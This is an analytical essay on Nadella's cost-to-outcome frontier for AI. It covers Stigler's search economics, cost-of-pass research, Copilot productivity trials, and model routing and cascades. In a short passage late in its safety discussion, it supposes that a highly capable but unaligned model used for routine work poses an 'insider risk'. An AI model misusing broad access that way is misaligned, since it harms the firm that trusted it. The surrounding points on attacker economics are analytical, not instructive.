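To choose a point on the frontier, a company needs to know when better results stop being worth the extra money. Nadella borrows his answer from the economist George Stigler, who asked in *The Economics of Information* (1961) how long a buyer should keep looking for a lower price.

Sellers often charge different prices for the same thing. In February 1959, Chicago dealers quoted from $2,350 to $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet, after an average amount of haggling. A buyer has to ask around to find the cheaper dealers, which takes time.

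In Stigler's example, half of the sellers charge $2 and half charge $3. A buyer who asks one seller expects to pay $2.50. If the buyer asks two and takes the lower price, the expected price falls to $2.25. It falls to $2.125 with three sellers and to about $2.06 with four. Each extra inquiry saves half as much as the one before. The buyer should stop when the expected saving from one more inquiry is less than its cost.

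If an inquiry costs ten cents, somebody buying one item should ask three sellers, because asking a fourth would save only about six cents. Somebody buying ten items should ask six, because each fall in price saves ten times as much. Searching also saves more when prices vary more, and if every seller charged $2.50, asking a second one would save nothing.

Nadella wants firms to treat intelligence the same way, asking "how much intelligence the task is worth" and adding more until the marginal return no longer covers the marginal cost. He tells them to spend it where "outcomes vary and stakes are high".

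Under the rule, with one attempt at each task and no checking, model B is worth using instead of model A if a success is worth more than $2.20. Model B costs $0.55 more and adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and $0.55 divided by 0.25 is $2.20.

Nadella is less exact about what the company should maximise. He writes of creating "the most economic value relative to cost", which sounds like a ratio. If a success is worth $10, model A produces an average of $7 in value for five cents, a ratio of 140 to 1. Model B produces $9.50 for 60 cents, or about 16 to 1. But after paying for the model, the company is left with $8.90 from model B and $6.95 from model A, so Stigler's rule favours model B. A manager who tried to get the highest return on every token would choose model A and make nearly $2 less per task.

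### Where the analogy breaks down

Stigler showed that returns to search always diminish. If a buyer draws prices at random from the same range, the expected lowest price falls by less with each draw. In a footnote, he credits the economist Robert Solow with pointing out the general result.

Returns to intelligence don't necessarily diminish in the same way. A small model might solve 2% of a set of difficult engineering problems, a medium one 3% and a large one 90%. A company that tried the small and medium models would see almost no improvement and stop before trying the large one. Nadella may well be right that many office tasks are saturated, but that is an observation about those tasks, so a company has to test whether it holds for its own.

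The bigger difference is that Stigler's buyer knows what each seller is offering. He is comparing prices of $2,350 and $2,515 for the same car. Nadella applies the framework to AI, where judging quality is most of the buyer's problem, because one model's answer may look just as good as another's and be wrong. Stigler deliberately left quality out of his paper, calling it "analytically more difficult" and writing that economics had not yet managed to specify it.

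His answer is that firms should write evals based on business outcomes. That would give them something more like a price to compare, if the evals measure what they care about. Writing the evals would also cost money, which should be included in the calculation.

For some tasks, nobody knows the value beforehand. Suppose a company has 1,000 old contracts, and one contains a clause that will cost it $1 million unless somebody finds it. Model A would find the clause 70% of the time and model B 95%. Using model B on all the contracts costs an extra $550 and raises the expected saving by $250,000. But a manager who looks at a few typical contracts will find nothing important in them and conclude that the cheaper model is good enough. The company can't use model B only on the contract that matters, because it doesn't yet know which one that is.

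In this example, the company at least knows that the clause exists. In research, or in a search for security flaws, it may not know whether there is anything to find. Stigler recognised the equivalent problem for shoppers but left it to others. He wrote that a buyer in a wholly new market would have "no idea of the rational amount of search", and would have to learn how much prices varied while searching.

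Nadella deals with part of it by telling firms to start with the most capable model they have and look for savings once they understand the task. That advice makes sense for a task a company will repeat thousands of times, because it can spread the cost of learning over all those runs, but it's less useful for a task the company will do only once.

In Stigler's model, the buyer decides in advance how many sellers to ask, which Burdett and Judd (1983), in *Equilibrium Price Dispersion*, call "nonsequential search". A company using AI can also improve on this method by trying a cheap model first and paying for a better one only if the answer fails a check. As with retries, this works only if the company can recognise a bad answer cheaply.

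### Shopping for a model

Stigler's argument applies better to choosing a supplier than to choosing how much intelligence to use on a task. A company that tests one more model is much like a buyer who visits one more dealer. It pays for the test once and, if the new model is cheaper, saves money on every later use.

Stigler also argued that, if prices stay the same, a repeat buyer should count the savings on all future purchases when deciding how long to search. Large buyers therefore have much more reason to search. Suppose a $5,000 test finds a model that saves one cent per claim. An insurer with a million claims a month recovers the cost in about two weeks, while one with 10,000 claims a month needs more than four years.

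By then the result would be useless. Stigler thought that price differences persisted mainly because "knowledge becomes obsolete", and AI is an extreme case. Nadella writes that the capabilities and costs of AI are "changing by the day", and imagines a firm adopting a new frontier model and removing it two days later because a smaller one will do. A large company might save a lot of money that way, but for a small one, finding the frontier could easily cost more than being on it is worth. Reusable evals would help, since the second test should cost much less than the first.

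Small firms also cannot assume that competition has made suppliers' offers equally good. Burdett and Judd showed that different prices for the same product can persist even when all buyers are identical and rational, and all sellers are too. Real AI suppliers and their customers are neither identical nor perfectly informed, so differences between offers are even less surprising.

Stigler expected specialist firms to collect and sell information as a market grew. He also expected these firms to tend towards monopoly, because gathering information costs about the same however many people use it. Independent testing companies now do some of this work for AI. Microsoft offers to do some of it too, by choosing models inside its products, but it also sells the computing and makes some of the models, so its choices may not be impartial.

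### Measuring cost and accuracy together

Academic researchers were working on a similar measure before Nadella adopted the phrase. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of an attempt by its probability of success to get the expected cost of one correct answer. This is the earlier formula with the cost of checking set to zero. The paper could omit that cost because it used benchmarks with known answers, which a company processing real claims doesn't have.

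They adapted the idea from production economics, including a 1957 paper by Michael Farrell about the cheapest way to produce a given output. For each problem, they estimate every model's success rate from repeated attempts and find the lowest expected cost. They do this separately for each problem because a model that always fails on one has an infinite expected cost there, which an average success rate would hide.

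They also include a human expert as one of the options. This keeps the cost finite when no model can solve a problem, and it means an AI system has to cost less than hiring somebody, which is often the comparison that matters most to a company.

Erol and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025 on six sets of problems. The figures below show the average cost of a correct answer for a company that could use one model or hire an expert, whichever was cheaper for each problem. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students.

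| | Llama-3.1-8B (small) | GPT-4o (large) | o3-mini (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | $0.00005 | $0.0023 | $0.0011 |
| GPQA Diamond | $18.58 | $14.07 | $8.18 |
| AIME 2024 | $15.33 | $14.01 | $2.03 |

These models are now obsolete, so the amounts are mostly of historical interest, but the pattern supports Nadella's view that the right model depends on the task. All of the models could add, so the smallest was the cheapest for addition. On the competition problems, o3-mini was the cheapest of the ten because it needed the expert's help least often. Reasoning models cost more per token than small ones, but on hard mathematics the difference was small compared with the cost of a person.

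The study also compares costs at constant quality, which Microsoft's efficiency figures don't do. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the cost of a correct answer on MATH-500, a set of competition-level problems, halved about every 2.6 months. For AIME, halving took 7.1 months. These rates come from fitted curves and describe only the part of the cost that was still falling. The starting point was the price of a human expert, so much of the fall came from models learning to solve problems they previously couldn't. The rates are therefore not a forecast for the price of routine office work.

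Erol and colleagues asked a model the same question three or four times and took the most common answer. This can make answers more accurate, but it didn't lower the cost of a correct answer on any of the six benchmarks. Three attempts cost three times as much, so the success rate on a problem would have to triple to keep the cost of a correct answer the same. This is a limitation of the measure, because a method that makes answers more accurate can still score worse.

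A business might still want to pay for the extra accuracy. A system that costs one cent and succeeds 33% of the time has the same cost of pass as one that costs three cents and succeeds 99% of the time. Almost any company would prefer the second system, since somebody has to find and deal with the failures. If checking adds one cent to each attempt, the cheaper system costs about six cents per success and the more reliable one about four.

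Agents are harder to compare because the same agent may take five steps on one attempt and 50 on the next. Erol and colleagues credit Sayash Kapoor and colleagues with arguing in 2024 that evaluations should use real dollar costs and account for this randomness. A cost-controlled leaderboard runs each agent several times on the same tasks and reports its average cost next to its score. An agent in tenth place may be the best choice for a customer with a small budget.

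Nadella supports his case by writing that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, recently ranked GitHub Copilot Fusion first on its coding agent index. That ranking is good evidence about quality, but a customer would need the cost per completed job for Fusion and its rivals to judge the saving of up to 77% that he claimed in October.

Microsoft's clearest current comparison is in computer security. On the July call, Nadella said that Microsoft had matched Mythos, Anthropic's much larger model, on the CyberGym security benchmark at half the cost. Microsoft's small model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, handled 90% of the tasks, and a frontier model handled the rest.

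A saving of only half is surprisingly small for a system that sends just 10% of tasks to the frontier model. If all the tasks were the same size, the small model would have to cost 44% as much per task as the frontier model. More likely, the tasks sent to the frontier model are difficult and account for a large part of the bill. The share of tasks that a small model can do is therefore a poor guide to how much money it saves.

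### Are there really two frontiers?

Nadella separates the cost-to-outcome frontier from the capability frontier because he thinks they raise different questions. He writes that people are debating how fast capability should advance because nobody yet understands how to scale up models while keeping them aligned and safe. He says this matters more as AI moves into areas such as cyber, cryptography and biology, where the same ability can help or harm. He welcomes that debate, then turns to what firms can do with the technology. He argues that advancing capability alone would be like building a "railroad to nowhere".

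He also praises the White House accord on superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*, notes that Microsoft isn't among the six companies that signed it in September. She adds that Nadella told the podcast 20VC in October that he had been wrong to think alignment would come with scale. His essay can be read as a serious attempt to broaden the discussion, but it also directs attention to the questions where Microsoft has the most to sell. Hunt (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, calls the essay a strong argument that seems convenient for the company behind Copilot.

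Microsoft makes money from both frontiers. It said in July that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue for the year came from customers other than frontier model companies, which implies that the frontier model companies paid it more than $21 billion. When an analyst asked how Microsoft would benefit if customers moved to open and custom models, Amy Hood replied that demand for Azure was growing whichever models they chose.

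The distinction is useful for a company deciding how to process claims, because it can make better use of existing models without waiting for anyone to settle the debate about more powerful ones. Even if developers stopped training more capable models, engineers could still improve software, clean up data and move routine work to smaller models.

But many cheap models depend on expensive ones. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one so it can do some of the same work at a lower cost. Nadella's method starts with a frontier model and uses the records of its work to choose or tune a cheaper replacement, as Unilever did for its trade claims.

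In the cost-of-pass study, Erol and colleagues calculated how much each group of models had lowered the cost of a correct answer, compared with what it would have been without them. Reasoning models, then the newest advance in capability, lowered it by 81% on AIME and 74% on MATH-500, but made no difference on two-digit addition. This suggests that a pause in capability gains would do little harm to firms whose tasks current models already do reliably, but would eventually limit savings on work they can't.

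Lower costs also give more people access to existing capabilities, including some who would misuse them. If the cost of finding a usable security flaw falls by half, an attacker with a fixed budget can find twice as many. A frontier model's developer can monitor its customers and cut them off, but it has much less control once somebody reproduces part of the model's ability in an open-weight model that anyone can download.

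The formula for the cost of a success suggests that attackers may benefit more than most businesses. An attempt to break into a system either works or it doesn't, so checking costs almost nothing. If checking is free, model A in the earlier example costs seven cents per success and model B costs 63 cents. A cheap model with many retries does best under these conditions, provided that it can do the task at all. Defenders can also use cheap models to look for flaws, but they have to confirm each one and repair it without breaking anything else.

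Nadella makes a good safety argument. He points out that using an extraordinarily capable but unaligned model for routine work may create an "insider risk", just as a company takes a risk by giving a new employee more access than the job requires. A small model that can only sort invoices has fewer ways to cause harm. Cheaper AI can therefore make an individual workflow safer, but it can also make dangerous abilities easier to obtain elsewhere. The firm choosing the model has a reason to consider only the first effect.

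## What counts as an outcome, and what studies of Copilot have found

A company can't work out the cost of a success until it has decided what counts as one. Nadella's standard in his December essay is demanding. He wants every AI system to produce a real-world result that the firm can check, and he calls any use of AI with no clear route to one "a cost, not an asset". Microsoft 365 Copilot is the obvious product to hold to this standard because researchers and governments have been studying it since 2023. Most of them measured time saved, which is only a step toward an outcome.

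### From tokens to profit

A company can measure an AI system at four levels. Activity is how much people use it, measured in prompts, tokens or, more loosely, paid seats. Output is what the system produces, such as a draft or code that programmers accept into a product. The outcome is the checkable result the work was meant to achieve, such as a claim settled correctly. Economic value is what the outcome is worth after costs, in the form of higher profit or better service.

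The four can move in different directions. In this invented example, a company pays 10,000 invoices a month. Its clerks cost $40,000 and pay 9,800 invoices correctly. The other 200 are mostly late and cost $20 each in fees. The company then spends $5,000 a month on an agent that matches each invoice to an order and prepares the payment.

| Level | Monthly measure | Before | With the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
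| Activity | Calls to a model | 0 | 80,000 |
| Output | Payments prepared within a day | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Outcome | Invoices paid correctly | 9,800 | 9,900 |
| Economic value | Total cost of staff, AI and errors | $44,000 | $60,000 |

The agent makes half as many mistakes as the clerks did, but it tends to pay the same invoice twice, which costs the company an average of $150 each time. The company still employs all its clerks. If it moves half of them to other work worth their wages, it gains $20,000 a month, and the agent leaves it $4,000 better off than before. The agent can therefore make or lose money depending on what managers do with the staff.

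A company ultimately cares about economic value, but profit also depends on sales, wages and much else, so the company can rarely tell from its accounts what one AI system contributed. Nadella's verified outcome is a sensible compromise because it is closer to economic value than a count of tokens, and a company can usually connect it to a particular system.

### Outcomes that are hard to verify

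Invoices are an easy case, because the company can compare each payment with an order. Office work is often harder to judge.

Some results take months to appear. An auditor may find a duplicate payment only at the end of the year, and a badly drafted contract may do no harm until a dispute arises. Nadella imagines firms replacing a model within days, so a company may scrap a system long before it learns how well it worked. The company can check a sample of payments each week, but it still has to find out later whether those checks predicted the final result.

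People and software also share the credit. Suppose a clerk alone would pay 98% of invoices correctly, an agent alone would pay 90%, and together they pay 99%. Adding the agent to the clerk gains one percentage point, but adding the clerk to the agent gains nine, so there is no single right way to divide the credit between them. A company deciding whether to buy the agent only has to compare the clerk's work with and without it. The agent is worth the extra percentage point plus whatever time the clerk saves.

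Saved time has value only if somebody uses it. An employer that pays a salary saves no money when an employee finishes an email sooner. In *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, the UK's Department for Business and Trade (2025) asked staff what they did with the time they saved. Some mentioned more strategic work, and others mentioned training sessions or a lunchtime walk. A walk may be good for the employee, and perhaps for their work that afternoon, but it won't appear in any of the department's measures.

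Rare, expensive errors are easy to miss in testing. If an agent makes one $50,000 mistake in every 5,000 invoices, its mistakes cost an average of $10 an invoice, which is more than the clerks cost. Yet a company that tests the agent on 500 invoices has a 90% chance of seeing no such mistake. It would need about 15,000 invoices without one to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 5,000. Nadella rightly tells firms to optimise for reliability as well as capability, but an eval of a few hundred cases can't measure how often such rare mistakes happen.

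A metric can also improve while the result it is meant to track gets worse. If managers reward a team for the share of invoices paid within a day, the team can set the agent to pay doubtful invoices instead of querying them. This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Nadella's method makes the problem more pressing because he wants firms to tune their models against their evals repeatedly, and each round favours whatever the eval rewards. It would help to also track a measure that nobody tunes for, such as complaints from suppliers.

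### A trial in 66 companies

The strongest evidence on Copilot comes from a randomised experiment by three Microsoft researchers and an economist at Harvard Business School. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm could buy only 300 licences at the time and agreed to allocate at least 50 of them at random. About half of the workers got Copilot for six months. The researchers used automatic records from Microsoft's software to measure how long people spent on email, meetings and documents, without seeing the content.

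Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Workers who were offered Copilot spent 1.3 hours less but replied to about the same number of conversations. They also had 1.4 more hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes when they didn't open their email.

They spent just as long in meetings, even though that was where they used Copilot most. Documents they wrote with colleagues went from creation to completion about 42 hours (14%) faster. But they didn't clearly complete more documents overall.

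Dillon and colleagues think this is because workers can change how they handle email on their own, whereas shortening meetings requires everyone's agreement. If they are right, a company that gave Copilot to everyone might gain more than the trial suggests, because the typical participant had only one close colleague with it. The researchers tested this by comparing workers who had more licensed colleagues with those who had fewer, and found no significant difference. But the test was weak, since even in the group with more, only 37% of close colleagues had access.

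The average worker with Copilot used it in 41% of weeks, and one in ten never used it. Firm averages ranged from 6% of weeks to 75%. The firm a person worked for explained more than twice as much of the variation in use between workers as the person's earlier work habits did, so training and management may matter a lot, although the study didn't measure either.

The most quoted estimate is that regular users, who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of their email time. To get this figure, Dillon and colleagues in effect divided the average saving for everyone offered Copilot, 1.3 hours, by the increase in the share of regular users, which their figures imply was about 36 percentage points. This assumes that occasional users saved nothing. If they did save some time, the estimate for regular users is too high because it includes that time as well.

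| Version of the paper | Saving for users | Saving for everyone offered Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier abstract | 3 hours a week (25%) | 1.4 hours |
| May 2025 | 3.6 hours (31%) | 1.3 hours |
| 2026 revision | About 2 hours (17%) | 1.4 hours |

The first row comes from Dillon and colleagues' abstract describing 6,000 workers, and the last from Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, a summary on a website for people who work with Microsoft 365. The reported saving for "users" has changed a lot, largely because the definition of a user has changed. In the 2026 version, the definition covers the 80% of licensed workers who used Copilot at all in the second half of the trial. The saving for everyone offered Copilot has barely changed. That figure is also more useful to a company considering buying Copilot for all its staff, because the company will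 pay for staff who don't use it too.

The choice of participants could have biased the results in either direction. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper by the Microsoft researchers, explains that most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the experiment because anyone who took part had only a 50% chance of getting a licence. But Dillon and colleagues suggest that firms may have picked people likely to be enthusiastic. The experiment also didn't measure productivity directly, so it can't show whether the emails got better or worse, or what people did with the time they saved.

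### Minutes saved, according to users

Governments have mostly asked users how much time they saved. The UK's Government Digital Service ran the largest of the early trials, the *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), with 20,000 licences across 12 organisations from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Most of the organisations blocked Copilot's access to the internet, according to the UK government, so staff were testing it mainly on internal documents. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The trial had no comparison group, so this figure depends entirely on how well people can guess how long their work would have taken without Copilot.

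The UK's Department for Work and Pensions gave Copilot licences to 3,549 office staff between October 2024 and March 2025. Its study (DWP, 2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 of them with those of 2,535 colleagues without Copilot in similar grades and business areas, and estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day.

That estimate was only 11 minutes before DWP adjusted for people's interest in AI. DWP says enthusiasts spend longer on these tasks anyway, so a simple comparison understates the time Copilot saves them. That may be right, but DWP measured their interest near the end of the trial, when months of using Copilot could have increased it. Adjusting for something the trial changed can make the estimate less accurate.

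The headline figure of 19 minutes a day is an average per task. DWP estimated savings on eight routine tasks, from nine minutes a day on summarising meetings to 26 on searching for information. Together these add up to 155 minutes, so the implied total is more than two and a half hours a day. That is hard to reconcile with the users' own estimates, since only 30% of them said they saved more than an hour. The study is better evidence that Copilot saved people some time than of how much time it saved.

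Of the DWP users who saved time, 89% said they spent it on other work, and around 60% said they used it to improve their work or to plan. These figures don't measure whether the department served the public better. Jobcentre staff, who deal with claimants, had no access to Copilot in the trial.

The trial by HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, had a better design. HMRC allocated 3,000 licences at random, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. After HMRC adjusted for uneven use and for the kinds of people who answer surveys, participants' reported savings were 2–3% of their working week, or about an hour. That is roughly 12 minutes a day, less than half of the 26 minutes in the earlier trial, which HMRC had also joined. The adjustments should make HMRC's figure more reliable, but some error remains despite the random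 allocation because users were still estimating their own savings.

The difference matters because governments are basing large decisions on such figures. In June, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the health service was extending Copilot after a 30,000-person trial with reported savings of 43 minutes per person per day. Across 505,000 people, that would save about 360,000 hours a day, compared with about 100,000 at HMRC's rate. Clinicians may have more paperwork that suits Copilot than tax officials do, but it would be useful to know how much of the gap comes from the work and how much from the way the savings were measured.

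### Faster slides, worse slides

The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at what people produced. It issued 1,000 licences for October to December 2024, about 70% to volunteers and 30% to randomly chosen staff. The department asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and estimating how long it would have taken without it, and received 300 usable diaries.

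The department then made two unusually strict adjustments. It counted time as lost instead of saved if somebody didn't use Copilot's output, or if they did the task only because they had Copilot.

| Task | Hours saved, as reported | Hours saved, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
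| Generating images | 1.5 | –0.5 |

The adjustment reduces the saving from drafting only a little, because people used the drafts and would have had to write them anyway. It reduces the saving from images much more, because many people made pictures they didn't need. The adjustment is arguably too harsh, since an analysis that somebody couldn't have done before may be worth more than the time it took. But it shows that a user can honestly report saving time on work the employer never wanted.

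Researchers from the department also watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A second analyst scored the results out of five without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
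| PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

Eleven people are too few to settle anything, and they may have differed in skill. Still, the slides are a good example of how output and outcome can differ. Copilot users finished nearly eight minutes sooner, but if correcting the slides took longer than that, using Copilot slowed them down overall. Completion times alone would have made this look like a success.

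The department found no robust evidence that saved time was making staff more productive, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement. Critics of Copilot can easily overstate these findings, because productivity wasn't a main aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it. Productivity may have risen without the evaluation detecting it.

### Why the numbers disagree

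| Trial | Period | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues | September 2023–October 2024 | Random licences, software records | 1.3 hours less email a week (about 15 minutes a day) |
| UK government | September–December 2024 | Users' estimates, no comparison group | 26 minutes a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | October–December 2024 | Diaries, usage records, observed tasks | Savings on most tasks, no robust evidence on productivity |
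| DWP | October 2024–March 2025 | Surveys of users and non-users | 19 minutes a day, averaged over eight tasks |
| HMRC, reported by Collab365 Spaces | Published in 2026 | Random licences, adjusted estimates by users | About 12 minutes a day |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Dillon and colleagues recorded time in particular applications, so they would miss a benefit such as being able to listen in a meeting instead of taking notes. Users can include such benefits in their own estimates, but they have to guess how long a task would have taken without Copilot, and people who like the product may overestimate.

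Who takes part can also affect the results. Volunteers held about 70% of the licences at the Department for Business and Trade but submitted 82% of the diaries. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency acknowledged that participants in its trial had volunteered, which introduced some selection bias. Random allocation solves this problem only if the researchers also count the people who never open the product or never answer the survey.

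Usage records show less use of Copilot than surveys do. At DWP, 65% of the users who answered the survey said they used Copilot every day. At the Department for Business and Trade, Microsoft's own dashboard showed about 30% of licence holders using it on a typical working day, with an average of 1.14 actions per person. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes for a person to save 26 minutes a day. A good summary of a long meeting might save that much time, but tidying up an email wouldn't. Use may have differed between the departments, and the average includes people on leave, but the gap is wide enough to make the self-reports seem optimistic.

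The records have the opposite weakness, because they don't show whether an action was useful. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), by Microsoft's researchers, estimates that 82–89% of use of Copilot's chat feature is for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT. That is good evidence that people are not just playing with it, but it doesn't show whether their work improved. The estimate also leaves out Copilot's use inside documents and emails.

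The two trials that assigned licences at random suggest that the average licence holder saves roughly 12 to 15 minutes a day, although one covers only email and the other relies on adjusted self-reports. That seems a reasonable estimate for Copilot in 2024, when it ran on models of the GPT-4 generation. It is weak evidence about Copilot at the end of 2026, which has much more capable models and can carry out whole tasks. Recent papers can still describe the older Copilot. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) surveyed staff at a German research organisation who had been nominated by their institutes and had received their licences in May 2024. A trial of the current agents could find much larger savings, or more expensive mistakes.

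### The cost side

Neither Dillon and colleagues nor DWP set out to compare the benefits of Copilot with its costs. The Department for Business and Trade left value for money and environmental impact to separate work. These studies can't show where Copilot sits on Nadella's cost-to-outcome frontier because they lack a full cost and mostly lack verified outcomes.

Time savings alone don't show whether Copilot is worth its price, because that also depends on how employees use the time. As a rough example, suppose a licence costs $30 a month and an employee's time costs $30 an hour. HMRC's saving of an hour a week is then worth about $130 a month, so the licence pays for itself if a quarter of the saved time goes into equally valuable work. That share seems modest, but it rises to more than half if the employee also uses $40 of credits a month.

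The employer has other costs too. Five hours of training take up $150 of the employee's time, the price of five months of the licence. Somebody has to manage access to sensitive documents and correct errors that get through. Time spent checking Copilot's output is harder to price. One DWP user had to go back and check that its results were relevant, and decided that doing the job by hand would have been better. A company should deduct checking time before it reports a saving, but employees can easily forget to count it when they fill in a survey.

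### What Microsoft publishes

Most of the figures Microsoft regularly reports measure activity. Paid seats and growth in credits are reasonable signs of demand, particularly if customers keep renewing after seeing their own results, but they don't show what customers got for their money.

Microsoft also counts what its customers build. On the July earnings call, it said that Levi Strauss was bringing more than 1,000 specialised agents onto one platform. That number doesn't show how much useful work the agents do, or whether a few of them do most of it. By Nadella's standard, each agent should have a verified outcome, and the total doesn't show how many do.

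Microsoft sometimes makes estimates sound firmer than they are. It described the UK government's results as equivalent to giving 1,130 civil servants a full year back, every year, and concluded that AI can deliver "measurable ROI, fast". Multiplying 26 minutes by 20,000 people and dividing by a working day of a little over seven and a half hours gives roughly that number. The figure is accurate only if every reported minute was real and useful. It also leaves out the cost of the licences, which is needed to calculate a return on investment.

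Customer stories come closer to outcomes. Microsoft quotes a DWP work coach who used Copilot to help a self-employed woman with social media posts and cost savings, after which she won seven new bookings within a week. She can check a booking, and she presumably cares about it more than minutes saved. But she and the coach did some of the work, and nobody knows how many bookings she would have won anyway. It's also puzzling that a work coach was in the trial, since work coaches are normally jobcentre staff and DWP said jobcentre staff had no access. The story shows that Copilot can be part of a good outcome, but to learn how often that happens, Microsoft's customers would need to hear about the clients who tried the same thing and got no bookings.

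Microsoft could produce better evidence, as its researchers showed when licences were scarce. Licences are no longer scarce, but large organisations still can't train everyone at once. An employer the size of NHS England could therefore choose at random which hospitals get Copilot first and compare them with those still waiting. It could measure an outcome patients would notice, such as how soon they receive a correct discharge letter, and everything the hospitals spent to achieve it.

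## Matching the model to the task

A company that can measure an outcome can look for a cheaper way to get it without waiting for a better model. It can already buy dozens of models at very different prices and combine them with ordinary software. Routing means choosing, for each request, a model or level of effort that should be good enough.

The insurance example shows how much routing could save. The small model settled 70% of claims correctly for $0.05 each, and the frontier model settled 95% for $0.60. If the company sends a random half of its claims to each model, it settles 82.5% correctly at an average of $0.325 per claim. That is about four times the cost of the small model with better context, which settled 82% for $0.08. If the frontier model gets right everything the small one does, and the company knows in advance which 25 claims in every 100 need it, sending only those to the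 frontier model settles 95% for about $0.19 per claim, less than a third of the cost of using it for everything. The results of real routing fall somewhere between these two cases.

### Nadella's five steps

In his December essay, Nadella sets out a method for finding the cheapest system that does the job:

1. Start from the outcome instead of the existing workflow, and use the most capable model available. The company learns what the task involves, finds missing context or tools, and collects traces, which are records of what the model did on each run.
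2. Write evals based on the business outcome, using real runs and feedback from users.
3. Use the traces and evals to choose or tune a model that fits the task. A small classifier may be enough, or conventional software that calls a model only where the job needs judgement.
4. Route by difficulty, so that routine work goes to smaller models and hard or unusual cases go to frontier models.
5. Repeat, using the evidence from each run to improve the context, tools, models and evals.

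Starting with the most capable model costs little and helps the company learn what is going wrong. In the example, running 1,000 claims through the frontier model costs $600, and paying people to check the results at $2 each costs $2,000. When a small model fails on a claim, the cause may be the model or a missing contract. If the best available model also fails, the company should probably find the contract.

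Everything after the second step depends on the evals. If they miss a kind of error, the company will choose a model that makes that error, send more work to it and record the result as an improvement.

Nadella expects software to take over the choice of model. "The last time I picked a model was never," he writes. He now mostly chooses a level of effort, and expects that choice to disappear too. On the October earnings call, Microsoft reported that 90% of Copilot queries used auto mode, which chooses among models for quality, speed and cost. People evidently accept automatic routing, but the figure doesn't measure how often the software chooses well, and Microsoft has its own reasons to prefer cheap models.

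### Decision engines

A decision engine, Nadella's name for a small, fast classifier, scores a fixed list of options in a single pass, whereas a chatbot writes its answer one token at a time. An insurer might use one to decide whether to pay a claim, reject it or pass it to a person. Nadella writes that such models choose in milliseconds at a fraction of the cost of a large language model, and that much of the economy depends on such narrow decisions.

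Microsoft sells its own decision engine, which answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, gives ratings, and grades the work of other AI systems. According to *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Jaloza, 2026), Microsoft built it by further training Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and plans to move it to other base models, including its own. The product is therefore itself an example of Nadella's third step.

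Microsoft says its model was the most accurate in a comparison covering 36 benchmarks and nearly 150,000 questions, and 35 times faster than OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Microsoft ran the comparison itself, though it says it kept the benchmarks out of the training. Speed matters because delays add up when an agent makes many decisions in a row. An extra tenth of a second on each of 20 decisions makes the user wait two seconds longer. Over 4,000 customers had tried the model within weeks, and Microsoft (2026) introduced version 1.1 on 18 November, less than six weeks after the first version.

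The scores may be more useful than the choices. Microsoft describes them as calibrated, which means about 90% of the answers with a score of 90% should be correct. A company can use the scores to decide when to pay for a better model.

### When a cascade saves money

In a cascade, a small model tries every task first, and a large one takes over only if the first answer fails a check. Suppose a company has tasks that are easier than the insurance claims. The small model costs $0.05, the large one costs $0.60, and 20% of the tasks go on to the large one. The average cost is:

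*$0.05 + (20% × $0.60) = $0.17*

The cascade costs 72% less than using the large model for everything, but that figure excludes the cost of checking answers, which has to be low. A ten-cent check reduces the saving to 55%, and a $2 check by a person makes the cascade far more expensive than the large model alone. Decision engines suit this job because they can check an answer at very low cost.

Any check will miss some errors. Suppose 4 in every 100 answers from the cascade contain an unnoticed error, compared with 1 in 100 from the large model alone. The company then saves 43 cents a task but accepts three more unnoticed errors per 100 tasks. The saving is gone once each error costs more than about $14 ($0.43 ÷ 0.03).

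| Cost of an unnoticed error | Total for 100 tasks, cascade | Total for 100 tasks, large model |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $21 | $61 |
| $14.33 | $74 | $74 |
| $100 | $417 | $160 |

Few companies would lose the same amount from an error on every task. Suppose an error costs $5 on 90% of tasks and $200 on the other 10%. For 100 tasks, the cascade costs $115 on average and the large model $84.50. If the company sends the high-stakes tasks straight to the large model and the rest through the cascade, the total falls to about $59. Nadella calls his fourth step routing by difficulty, but he also recommends routing by stakes, as the company does here. A rule based on the size of the claim could do this without AI.

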